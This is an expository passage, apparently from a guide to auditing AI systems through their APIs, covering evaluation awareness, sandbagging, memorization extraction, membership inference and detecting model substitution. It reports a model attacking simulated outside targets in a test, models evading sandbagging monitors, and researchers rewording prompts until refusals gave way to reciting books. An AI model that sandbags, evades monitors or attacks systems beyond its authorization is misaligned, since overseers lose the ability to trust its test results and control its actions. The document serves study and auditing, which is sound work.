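A test can also overstate danger, because a model may misbehave if it concludes that nothing in the test is real. AISI gave Astra hard cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake, and AISI couldn't yet tell how much this influenced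 the attacks. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the results would be much weaker evidence of danger.

### More realistic tests

One response to evaluation awareness is to make tests look more like ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to AI agents, kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra continue from there, while another model simulated the results of Astra's actions. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these cases, compared with 41.1% in Apollo's tests. Realism probably accounts for part of the difference, but OpenAI and Apollo also used different tasks and measured awareness differently.

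The simulation wasn't perfect either. In the original conversations, which came from several models, the rate was only 0.76%. When OpenAI had a judge model pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones, it picked Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. When OpenAI left out every task on which either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol had expressed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehavior. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness that never appeared in the reasoning still could.

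Outside auditors rarely have thousands of real conversations to replay. This matters less for the hiring assistant, because a well-made CV resembles what real customers send. Tests for dangerous behavior are harder to disguise, because they need a dramatic temptation. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic on its decision not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often recognized the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to show how it would behave in similar real situations.

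### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognizes a test of its abilities could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's actions alone can't show conclusively whether it is underperforming on purpose or lacks the ability. Astra could evade monitors designed to detect sandbagging when OpenAI instructed it to underperform without getting caught. The news site Transformer quotes the system card as saying that if Astra tried this covertly, OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it." These tests don't show that Astra sandbags without being told to. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, which is informative only to the extent that the monitoring would have caught it.

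Taylor and colleagues tested how well human auditors can detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team had to find the sandbagging models. In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours to read replies, try different prompts and use lie detectors based on the models' internal activity. It classified one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and labelling all three honest ones as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on one demonstration raised the scores of every sandbagging model, but it also raised some honest models' scores, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

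Flipping a coin for each model would have been right about two or three of them on average. But the exercise doesn't give a detection rate for real audits, because the first team had set out to fool the second, and there was only one team of auditors and very few models. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that reasons openly about underperforming might be easier to catch, while one that adapts to the auditor might be harder to catch.

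An API auditor can catch clumsy sandbagging. On 200 questions with four options each, a model that guesses gets about 50 right. A model that gets only 20 right is probably using knowledge of the right answers to avoid them, unless the auditor's answer key is wrong. However, a model that aimed for 60 would look like an honest model with little knowledge of the subject.

### What a careful negative finding may state

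Finding no fault is stronger evidence that none exists if the auditor knows how often her search finds faults that are there. She can't plant faults in the recruitment firm's assistant, but she can build a test version by renting a language model and writing her own system prompt. A colleague prepares 40 versions and hides a rule, such as rejecting applicants from a certain town, in 20 of them. She audits all 40 without knowing which ones contain a rule. If she finds 17 of the 20 hidden rules, her estimated detection rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 95%. The other 20 versions show how often she reports a rule that isn't there.

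She can then work out how much a clean search should reassure her:

chance that a fault remains = q × (1 − s) / (q × (1 − s) + 1 − q)

Here q is the chance, before the search, that the system has a fault of this kind, and s is the share of such faults that the search finds. The formula assumes that she checks and dismisses any false alarms. If q is 10% and s is 85%, a clean search lowers the chance to 1.6%. If she instead sends 100,000 random CVs to look for a one-in-a-million trigger, s is 9.5% and the chance falls only to 9.1%. Neither figure applies to kinds of fault that her colleague didn't plant.

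For the hiring assistant, she might write: "Between December 1 and 5, 2026, we tested CVs naming 50 rival firms, sending each version 20 times, and found no firm whose former staff this endpoint always rejected. The same method found 17 of 20 rules hidden in a test system. We did not test other employers, other languages or scanned documents." She shouldn't write that the assistant has no hidden rules.

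An auditor who reports on an ability also has to describe how she tried to elicit it. For hacking skills, she could write: "With the attached prompts, a command line and up to 50 million tokens per task, this endpoint completed none of 40 tasks. It refused 12 and was still making progress on the other 28 when the budget ran out." Readers can then see that a larger budget or a way around the refusals might change the result. She should also report how often the model's reasoning mentioned being tested or, if the API doesn't return the reasoning, that she couldn't check.

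OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack decoy systems planted near very hard hacking tasks. Astra never did, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs. According to the card, Astra's result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in the real world, because the test covered only two planted services in unusually difficult tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted in Transformer, took such sharp drops on specific tests as a sign that OpenAI had covered up particular problems without fixing their cause. OpenAI replies that it didn't build training exercises to target this test, though it did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. An outsider can't settle this disagreement by repeating the same test. New tests that OpenAI hasn't seen would be better evidence, but even if Astra attacked nothing in them, that result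 would apply only to the situations they covered.

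## Can outputs show what a model was trained on or how it is built?

Suppose a job board suspects that the model behind the hiring assistant was trained on CVs uploaded by the board's users. The board can't inspect the training data, so it asks the auditor what she can find out from the assistant's answers. Her strongest evidence would be the model reproducing a long, distinctive passage from one of those CVs word for word. Statistical tests of whether a model has seen a text give much weaker evidence, and the model's own statements about its training prove little.

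### How long a match has to be

A model that has never seen a text can still match a few words of it by chance. If it guesses each next word correctly half the time, it has a 3% chance of matching five words in a row, and a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tries. For 37 words, the chance in a single try is about 1 in 137 billion. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, as Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*.

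The passage must also be distinctive, because a model could have learned a standard equal-opportunities paragraph from many sources. The prompt must not reveal the passage either. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested a published method of searching for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. It worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained, so success with this method is not evidence of memorization.

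To distinguish memorized text from text that is merely predictable, researchers recommend running the same test on similar texts that the model can't have seen. They did this with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from later entries. Given 50 tokens of each passage, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization rate could be ordinary predictability. It reproduced the next 50 tokens for 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the 5,000 later ones, which turned out to have been in the training data.

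An auditor who fails to extract a passage cannot conclude that the model was not trained on it. Cooper and colleagues used the weights of Llama 3.1 70B to calculate the probability of every passage in *The Da Vinci Code*. Passages covering 68.5% of the book had higher probabilities than any original passage in a later book by the same author, which they took as evidence of memorization. Passages covering only 12.3% were likely to appear within 100,000 tries, so an auditor who could only sample replies would miss most of the memorized text.

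### Books from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered long passages from four commercial models through their APIs in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and told it to continue the text exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers resent the instruction with random changes to its spelling, capitals and word order until a version got through. Then they kept asking for more, without supplying any more of the book. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book nearly word for word and in the right order. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they got:

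| Model | Share of book recovered | Altered prompts needed | Cost of the continuation | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None | $2.44 | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None | $8.16 | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 | 821 words |

Each row is a single run with settings chosen to get the most text from that model, so the table doesn't rank the models. Runs on this book also recovered an unusually large amount of text. Most runs on the thirteen books recovered 10% or less, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned at least 94% of four books, two of them in copyright. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text from it when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals.

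As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried the procedure on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and the procedure failed at the first step. It failed at the same step on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in a collection that developers have widely used for training.

The long matches show that these models had stored the recovered passages, so the passages must have been in their training data in some form. They don't show where the developers got the passages, how often ordinary customers receive such text, or whether the copying is unlawful. Courts have differed on that last question. A German court ruled that both the memorized text inside a model and the text it outputs can be infringing copies, and OpenAI has appealed. Two US judges found that training can be fair use, and noted that the authors who sued had not shown substantial reproduction. Exact matches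 may also be too narrow a test of copying. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a model can sometimes produce a near-verbatim copy of a work that nobody can extract verbatim.

### A disputed figure

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, went beyond API-only access by fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. They gave the models summaries of books not in the fine-tuning data and sampled 100 replies to each. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the longest exact passage from any of the three models was more than 460 words long.

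They also reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. That figure counts every match of five words or more, pooled over all the replies. Cooper, who also worked on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, argues that the figure isn't valid evidence of memorization, because five words can match by chance and the summaries may have supplied the words. GPT-4o scored 19.4% on the same measure for *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning on synthetic stories, which was supposed to produce almost no extraction.

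The breakdown of matches by length in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* supports part of this objection. When the models had been fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. The long runs are still hard to explain without memorization, and for *Coraline* they covered 69% of the book. Someone would have to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, as Cooper suggests, to find out how much of the rest reflects memorization.

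To find the source of the text, Liu and colleagues also searched two large web collections for the longest passages. They found no exact match for about 61% of them, while 80 of the 81 test books appear in pirated collections. They call this strong circumstantial evidence that some models learned from complete pirated copies. But when they ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, only about 13% of the passages over 150 words were missing from the web collections, so ordinary web pages could account for most of them. The job board would have the same difficulty, because even if the model recited one of its CVs in full, the applicant might have posted the same CV on a personal website.

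### How a membership test works

If the model won't recite a text, the auditor can look for subtler signs that it has seen the text before. Researchers call this membership inference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) described the basic version in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They trained a second model to spot differences between a system's predictions on its training data and its predictions on other data. With language models, the simplest test uses the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text:

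loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token | the text before it)

Here n is the number of tokens. A low loss may mean that the model has seen the text, but it may also mean that the text is dull. Many CVs contain "responsible for managing a team of", and any good model can finish that phrase. The auditor therefore needs a set of CVs known not to have been in the training data, to see how often such CVs score as low as the suspect one:

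p-value = (1 + number of unused CVs that score at least as low) / (number of unused CVs + 1)

If 9 of 999 unused CVs score at least as low as the suspect CV, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 1%. This is the test's false-positive rate only if the unused CVs resemble the suspect one in every way that affects the score, apart from whether the developer used them for training.

### A black-box test from November 2026

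Computing the loss requires logprobs, which many APIs no longer return. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test that needs only text. It cuts off a document from the suspect dataset at a chosen point and asks the model for the next token, then repeats the request with extracts from three similar documents placed before it. The extracts supply the dataset's style and vocabulary, which corrects some wrong predictions if the model has never seen the dataset, but they mostly interfere with its predictions if it has memorized the document.

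The score is the share of changed guesses that got worse. In one example, the extracts corrected 2 guesses and made 11 worse in a document from the training data, a score of 0.85. In an unseen document, they corrected 10 and made 1 worse, a score of 0.09. Guesses change at only about a tenth of positions, so the test picks 16 positions per document from the words that the document shares with the extracts. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 queries.

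On 11 open models with known training data, the test separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an AUROC of 0.952. The best method that uses logprobs scored 0.961, while simpler logprob methods scored between 0.585 and 0.759 and earlier text-only methods between 0.562 and 0.732. These scores are for whole datasets, and on single documents the test scored only about 0.74 in the experiments used to tune it. All the unseen datasets were newer than the models, so the test may partly have been detecting the age of the text, as Lau and colleagues acknowledge.

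The test did poorly on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered like an assistant instead of continuing the document, which made their results unreliable. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets they had probably seen scored close to datasets from 2026. Better models also guess more tokens correctly without help, which leaves fewer guesses for the extracts to change. The paper concludes that "black-box evidence alone cannot prove that specific data was used in training."

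### Why the false-positive rate stays unknown

To know the false-positive rate for a particular CV, the auditor would have to know how the same model would score it if the developer had left it out of the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that an outsider can't test this, because the training data and methods are secret and retraining a large model is far too expensive.

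Auditors often test whether a model was trained on certain texts by comparing them with texts written after the training cutoff. The later texts also differ in topic and style, so the test may detect only newer software names in a 2026 CV rather than whether the model was trained on it. Auditors can reduce this problem by comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff, but the developer may have last collected texts from that source a year earlier, in which case neither set was in the training data.

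Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts can also mislead, even though the author could have published any of the drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and might have called him Leo Osborne. A model that was not trained on the book would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because the book's publication led other people to write reviews, fan sites and news stories about Harry Potter, and the model was trained on those.

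In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that the tests also frequently flag texts that merely resemble something in the training data. A company could use these false positives in court to discredit an auditor. If a developer trained on a paraphrase or a slightly edited copy of a text, it isn't clear whether the original should count as being in the training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls membership an inherently fuzzy concept.

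The comparisons by Cooper and colleagues also depend on well-matched texts. A poor match matters less for long passages, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce one without having seen it.

### Markers planted before training

A data owner who plans ahead can avoid the problem by adding something random to the data before anyone collects it. The job board could hide a code in each public profile, chosen at random from 1,000 possibilities. If a developer later trains on the profiles, the model may find the real code more likely than the other 999. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the real code ranks among the top k, then

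false-positive rate ≤ k / number of possible codes

A model that never saw the code has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking it first, whatever else it learned. The code must be meaningless so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. An auditor without logprobs could ask the model to complete the profile and check whether it produces the right code, which a model that never saw the code also has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing in a single try. But a model may not memorize a code it saw only once, so a wrong answer would be weak evidence that the code was not in its training data.

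In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) spread the marker through a whole dataset. They picked 250 pairs of common words at random and had a language model lightly reword the entries so that the two words of a pair appeared together more often. They then fine-tuned small models on the result, collected 20,000 replies from each, and checked whether the secret pairs appeared together more often than other pairs. With the false-positive rate capped at 5%, they detected the marker in 58 of 60 runs. The method still worked when the marked data was less than 5% of the fine-tuning text. They did not test pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, where one dataset would usually be a much smaller share of the text.

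Neither method helps the job board with CVs that a developer has already collected.

### What the model says about its training

If the auditor asks the assistant whether it learned from the job board's CVs, the answer will probably be fluent, but it is weak evidence. A language model has no list of its training documents to consult, and the system prompt may include instructions for answering such questions. Knowing about a text is also weak evidence of having seen it. Zhang and colleagues mention a group of authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarize their books, which a model could learn to do from the books' Wikipedia pages. If the assistant names a particular CV, it is still worth trying to get it to reproduce the text.

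### How an API revealed a model's width

API outputs can occasionally reveal how a model is built. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* how to recover a model's hidden dimension, or width. This is the number of values, h, that the model has for a position just before it calculates the logits. The last step multiplies those values by a fixed table of weights, W:

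logits = W × (the h hidden values)

A vocabulary often has tens of thousands of tokens, but the model computes all their logits from the same h values. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had three tokens, every set of logits would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. Once the auditor had two independent sets, she could write any later set as a weighted sum of those two. For a real model, she collects the logits for thousands of random prompts and counts how many sets are independent, and that count stops rising at h.

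Commercial APIs returned logprobs for only the few likeliest tokens, but customers could push a chosen token i into that list by adding a large bias, B, to its logit. Subtracting the logprob of an unbiased token r in the same reply gives

logprob(i) − logprob(r) = logit(i) + B − logit(r)

B is known, so the attacker can recover the difference between the two logits, and can repeat this for the other tokens.

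Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to find that OpenAI's ada and babbage models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and to recover the models' final weight matrices up to a mathematical transformation. They also recovered the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $200. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

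### Size, training method and cause

Width is only a rough guide to a model's size, because models of the same width can have different numbers of layers. Price and speed are no better, since they also depend on the provider's hardware, server load and profit margin.

Outputs rarely identify the training method either. Liu and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, before instruction training, scored as high as 92% on their five-word measure and reproduced up to 2,680 words in a row. The instruction-tuned version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning brought the score back up to between 49.7% and 80.3%. They could attribute the drop to instruction training because the weights of both versions are public. An auditor who could query only the instruction-tuned version might have concluded that it had never stored the books.

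The auditor also usually can't determine what causes a behavior. The hiring assistant's age gap could come from a line in the system prompt, biased hiring decisions in its fine-tuning data, or associations it learned from the web. She can still narrow down which details in a CV matter. If adding a recent certificate to the older applicants' CVs closes the gap, the assistant is probably responding to recent qualifications, though she still wouldn't know which part of the system makes it do so.

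### Why explanations don't settle it

The assistant explains each verdict in two sentences, but this explanation is also generated text and may not describe the calculation behind the verdict. Suppose the assistant rejects a CV with a 1985 graduation date for "limited digital skills" but recommends an identical CV with a 2015 graduation date. If this happens consistently over many repeats, the date affects the verdict and the explanation omits it.

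The auditor can test the stated reason by adding digital skills to the 1985 CV. If the assistant rejects the edited CV just as often, the stated reason probably wasn't what mattered. If it rejects the edited CV less often, digital skills do matter, but she learns this from the change in verdicts, not from the explanation.

If a rounding error causes an assistant to hold an application, the assistant will still give reasons for the hold. Those reasons can sound reasonable, but none of them will mention rounding.

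## Is the system behind the API the one named, and is it still the one tested?

An audit result applies to whatever system answered the queries. Suppose the recruitment firm says its assistant runs on Llama 3.1 70B, which it rents from a hosting company. The host could save money by serving a smaller Llama, or a compressed copy that stores the weights with fewer digits, for some or all requests. It could also serve the right model in December and a different one in January. In each case, the auditor would get the same form of response, a verdict and two sentences of explanation.

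Auditors can rarely identify a model by asking it what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models named at most their model family and developer, and correctly answered fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or compression. A system prompt beginning "You are LLaMA" made three other companies' models much less likely to name even the right family.

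### Comparing the endpoint with a trusted copy

An auditor with enough computing power can download Llama's weights, run the model, and compare its answers with the endpoint's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this comparison as a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source.

She picks 25 prompts and collects ten answers to each from the endpoint and ten from her copy, with the same settings. She measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character. Then she calculates

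distance = average similarity within the copy's answers + average similarity within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If the same model wrote both sets, the endpoint's answers resemble the copy's answers about as much as the copy's answers resemble each other, and the distance is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 40 characters within one set, 42 within the other and 35 between the two, which gives a distance of 40 + 42 − 2 × 35 = 12. To test whether 12 is large, the auditor shuffles the labels "copy" and "endpoint" among the answers at random and recalculates the distance, repeating this a thousand times. If only 8 of the thousand shuffles give a distance of 12 or more, the p-value is 0.8%, and chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

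In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four Llama models. They ran trusted copies of each model at two common levels of precision and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both copies. They flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than $1. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But its answers also varied less than the original's, which a lower temperature could explain. A flag therefore shows that the answers differ, not that the host swapped the model. One of the three researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

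Those endpoints have since changed or closed, but hosts still differed a year later. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison by Moonshot AI, the developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2. On some hosts, the model's tool use was only 61–72% similar to Moonshot's reference.

### Where comparing text falls short

Substitution is hard to detect when a host sends only some requests to a cheaper model, because most answers still come from the named one. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from an 8-bit copy of a 70B Llama model, model equality testing detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is also its false-positive rate. For smaller models, it detected compressed copies less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the copy. Benchmarks did no better, with a compressed Llama 3 70B scoring 77.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge,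 against 78.2% for the original.

The test can also flag honest hosts. In a comparison reported in *KBF*, it raised an alarm in 29 of 30 trials on endpoints that served the right model under various role prompts, temperatures and attached documents. An equality test is meant to detect any difference in the answers, so these alarms are correct by that standard, but an auditor who read them as proof of substitution would wrongly accuse the host each time.

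Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that a missing space could cause a test to flag an API. One API dropped the space at the start of each answer, and model equality testing flagged it every time. With the space restored, the test flagged it 21% of the time.

A rank-based test needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, so the queries look like ordinary traffic. The auditor collects 100 answers to the same prompt from her trusted copy of the model and ranks all 101 by how unlikely their tokens are under that copy. If the same model produced them all, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 prompts, about ten of the endpoint's answers should fall in each tenth of the ranking. If too many fall near one end, the endpoint differs from her copy in some way.

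Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from a substitute model, from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over that range. When the substitute was a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B, their test averaged 39% and model equality testing averaged 21%. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with honest differences more directly. Their test uses the auditor's copy to give each answer a score:

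z = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The surprise of a token is its logprob with the sign reversed, and the surprise of an answer is the sum over its tokens. If an honest host uses a different temperature or penalizes repetition, the scores of all the answers shift together, whereas if a second model writes a tenth of the answers, a few of them stand out. The auditor therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores average about zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the limit on that count, she runs her own copy under 16 to 19 configurations that an honest host might use and takes the highest limit that any of them requires. In one setting, that limit was 7 answers out of 200.

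The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints for two open-weight models. In simulations where the host sent 10% of 200 requests to another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and answer length. Model equality testing and the rank-based test, calibrated for the same honest configurations, detected none of the 10% substitutions they were tried on.

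The *API-TAIL* test detected at most 7% of substitutions in long answers, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's platform. It also failed to flag short answers from 4-bit copies. The result depends on which configurations the auditor considers honest. When those configurations left out repetition penalties, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint 27% of the time, because that endpoint applies one.

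### When only the developer has the weights

An auditor can't download GPT-6 Astra, so she has no trusted, independent copy to compare with OpenAI's own endpoint. For anyone outside OpenAI and its partners, "GPT-6 Astra" means whatever OpenAI's API serves under that name. The auditor can still check whether a reseller's endpoint behaves like one she trusts, or whether an endpoint behaves as it did last month.

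*KBF* compares resellers' answers with a trusted endpoint's on questions about obscure facts. The questions are obscure enough that different models give different numbers, but not so obscure that one model's answer changes from one try to the next. The answers are often wrong, but they are still useful because the auditor is checking whether they agree. In tests on four models, each repeated its own answers 84–93% of the time, and the other models matched them 44–79% of the time.

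For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the trusted endpoint gave different answers than it had earlier on 1.3% of 224 questions. To allow for chance, the method takes the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for this rate, about 4.4%, and flags a reseller whose answers differ from the trusted endpoint's significantly more often than that. One reseller's answers differed on 5.4% of questions, which was not significantly above the threshold, so it passed. Another's differed on 13.4%, and it failed. The trusted endpoint was Google's cloud service, reached through OpenRouter, so these verdicts depend on both companies having supplied the real model.

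Across 16 models, the method detected all 155 swaps to a model in the same or a lower price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons with no swap, or in 28 more in September 2026, though zero in 44 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 6.6%. Partial swaps were harder to detect. In simulations with budget substitutes, the substitute had to handle at least 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models, for the method to reach 95% detection. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of finding the questions.

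*KBF* flagged seven of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms, and six of those seven were advertised as Claude models. It flagged none of the six GPT-5.4 endpoints. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and the method flagged the cheaper version on five platforms but the more expensive version on only one. This pattern is consistent with platforms cutting costs, but it doesn't show what they were serving.

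All of this is hard to apply to the hiring assistant, which takes CVs and returns verdicts. The auditor can't ask it for obscure facts. Even a perfect copy of the model would answer differently without the firm's system prompt, so her best reference is the assistant's past behavior.

### Detecting changes from logprobs

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitor endpoints by sending a single letter, "x", and asking for one token in reply. They record the logprobs of the likeliest tokens and average them over repeated requests, because rounding moves them slightly each time. Then they compare two periods:

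S = average over tokens of |mean logprob in the first period − mean logprob in the second|

Shuffling the labels again shows how large S can get by chance. Fine-tuning or compression usually alters all of a model's weights, so the prompt needn't be related to the change. In laboratory tests on five small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

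The researchers monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms they counted only large shifts, where S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints:

| Provider | Endpoints | Years of monitoring, all endpoints combined | Suspected changes |
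|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Four others | 17 | 4.6 | 3 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because the weights are public. OpenAI's endpoints had no recorded changes, which is probably not luck. At the average rate of 0.86 changes a year, they would have had about six, and the chance of none would be 0.3%. But by the rule of three, their true rate could still be as high as 0.43 a year, and smaller changes would not have been counted.

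Chauvin and colleagues asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned logprobs. GPT-6 Astra, as described earlier, returns none.

### Near-tied prompts

Text alone can reveal a small change to the model if the auditor picks prompts where the two most likely next tokens are nearly tied. On these prompts, repeated requests return a mixture of both tokens even at temperature 0, because rounding varies between requests. If an update raises one of the two logits by 0.05, the model returns that token every time. The same update would not change the output on a prompt where the top token's logit leads by 3.

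Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change in the weights disappears if a single token is the most likely, but grows without limit for almost any change if two or more tokens tie for most likely. They call prompts that produce such a tie border inputs. To find them, their method, B3IT, sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer.

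The monitoring uses five of these prompts. The researchers send each one 50 times at the start and three times at every later check. With a perfect tie, three replies agree by chance a quarter of the time, so a match on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance that all five prompts give three matching replies is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Real ties are less even, which makes false alarms more common, so the researchers count a change only if it lasts at least four days.

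B3IT found border inputs on 78% of 131 cheap endpoints covering 78 models and 34 providers. In laboratory tests, it reached an AUROC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year, while the best earlier text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost. In a separate field test on 53 endpoints from an earlier selection, daily checks found lasting changes on eight in 23 days. At those endpoints' prices, hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 a year per endpoint.

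B3IT failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first token. It also works best at temperature 0, which GPT-6 Astra and several recent Claude models don't accept, so an auditor of those models has to compare larger samples of ordinary replies.

### Two incidents that companies documented

In 2025 Anthropic published an account of faults in the systems that serve its models. Chauvin and colleagues cite its description of routing errors that sent requests to misconfigured servers, and report that the faults went undetected for weeks. In the worst hour, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug that kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens. Some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

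An audit during that hour would have measured a mixture of the working system and the faulty one. If the working system fails on 1% of CVs and the faulty one on 10%, then with 16% of requests affected the measured rate is 0.84 × 1% + 0.16 × 10%, or about 2.4%. A second auditor a month later could not have reproduced that figure.

The other case is from January 2026, during the B3IT field test. According to its public changelog, the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on January 29 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. B3IT detected the switch from the outside. The researchers also saw changes to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at two other hosts, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI's changelog shows that it redirected that model to a later version on January 23, so the two hosts may have made a similar swap.

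Together AI announced its redirects, but a program that kept requesting the old Mistral model would have received answers from the new one, and an auditor who didn't read the changelog could easily have attributed those answers to the old model.

### Aliases and dated versions

Some model names, such as "gpt-4o", are aliases that the provider can point at a newer version at any time. A dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, names one release. Chauvin and colleagues note that providers typically offer pinned versions like this, which signal that the endpoint will keep serving the same model, but that users have no practical way to verify that it does.

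The field study found one change between June and December 2025 on the endpoint that Microsoft's Azure served as gpt-4o, an undated name, and none on OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a dated one. This is what one would expect if dated names are more stable, but a single example of each is weak evidence.

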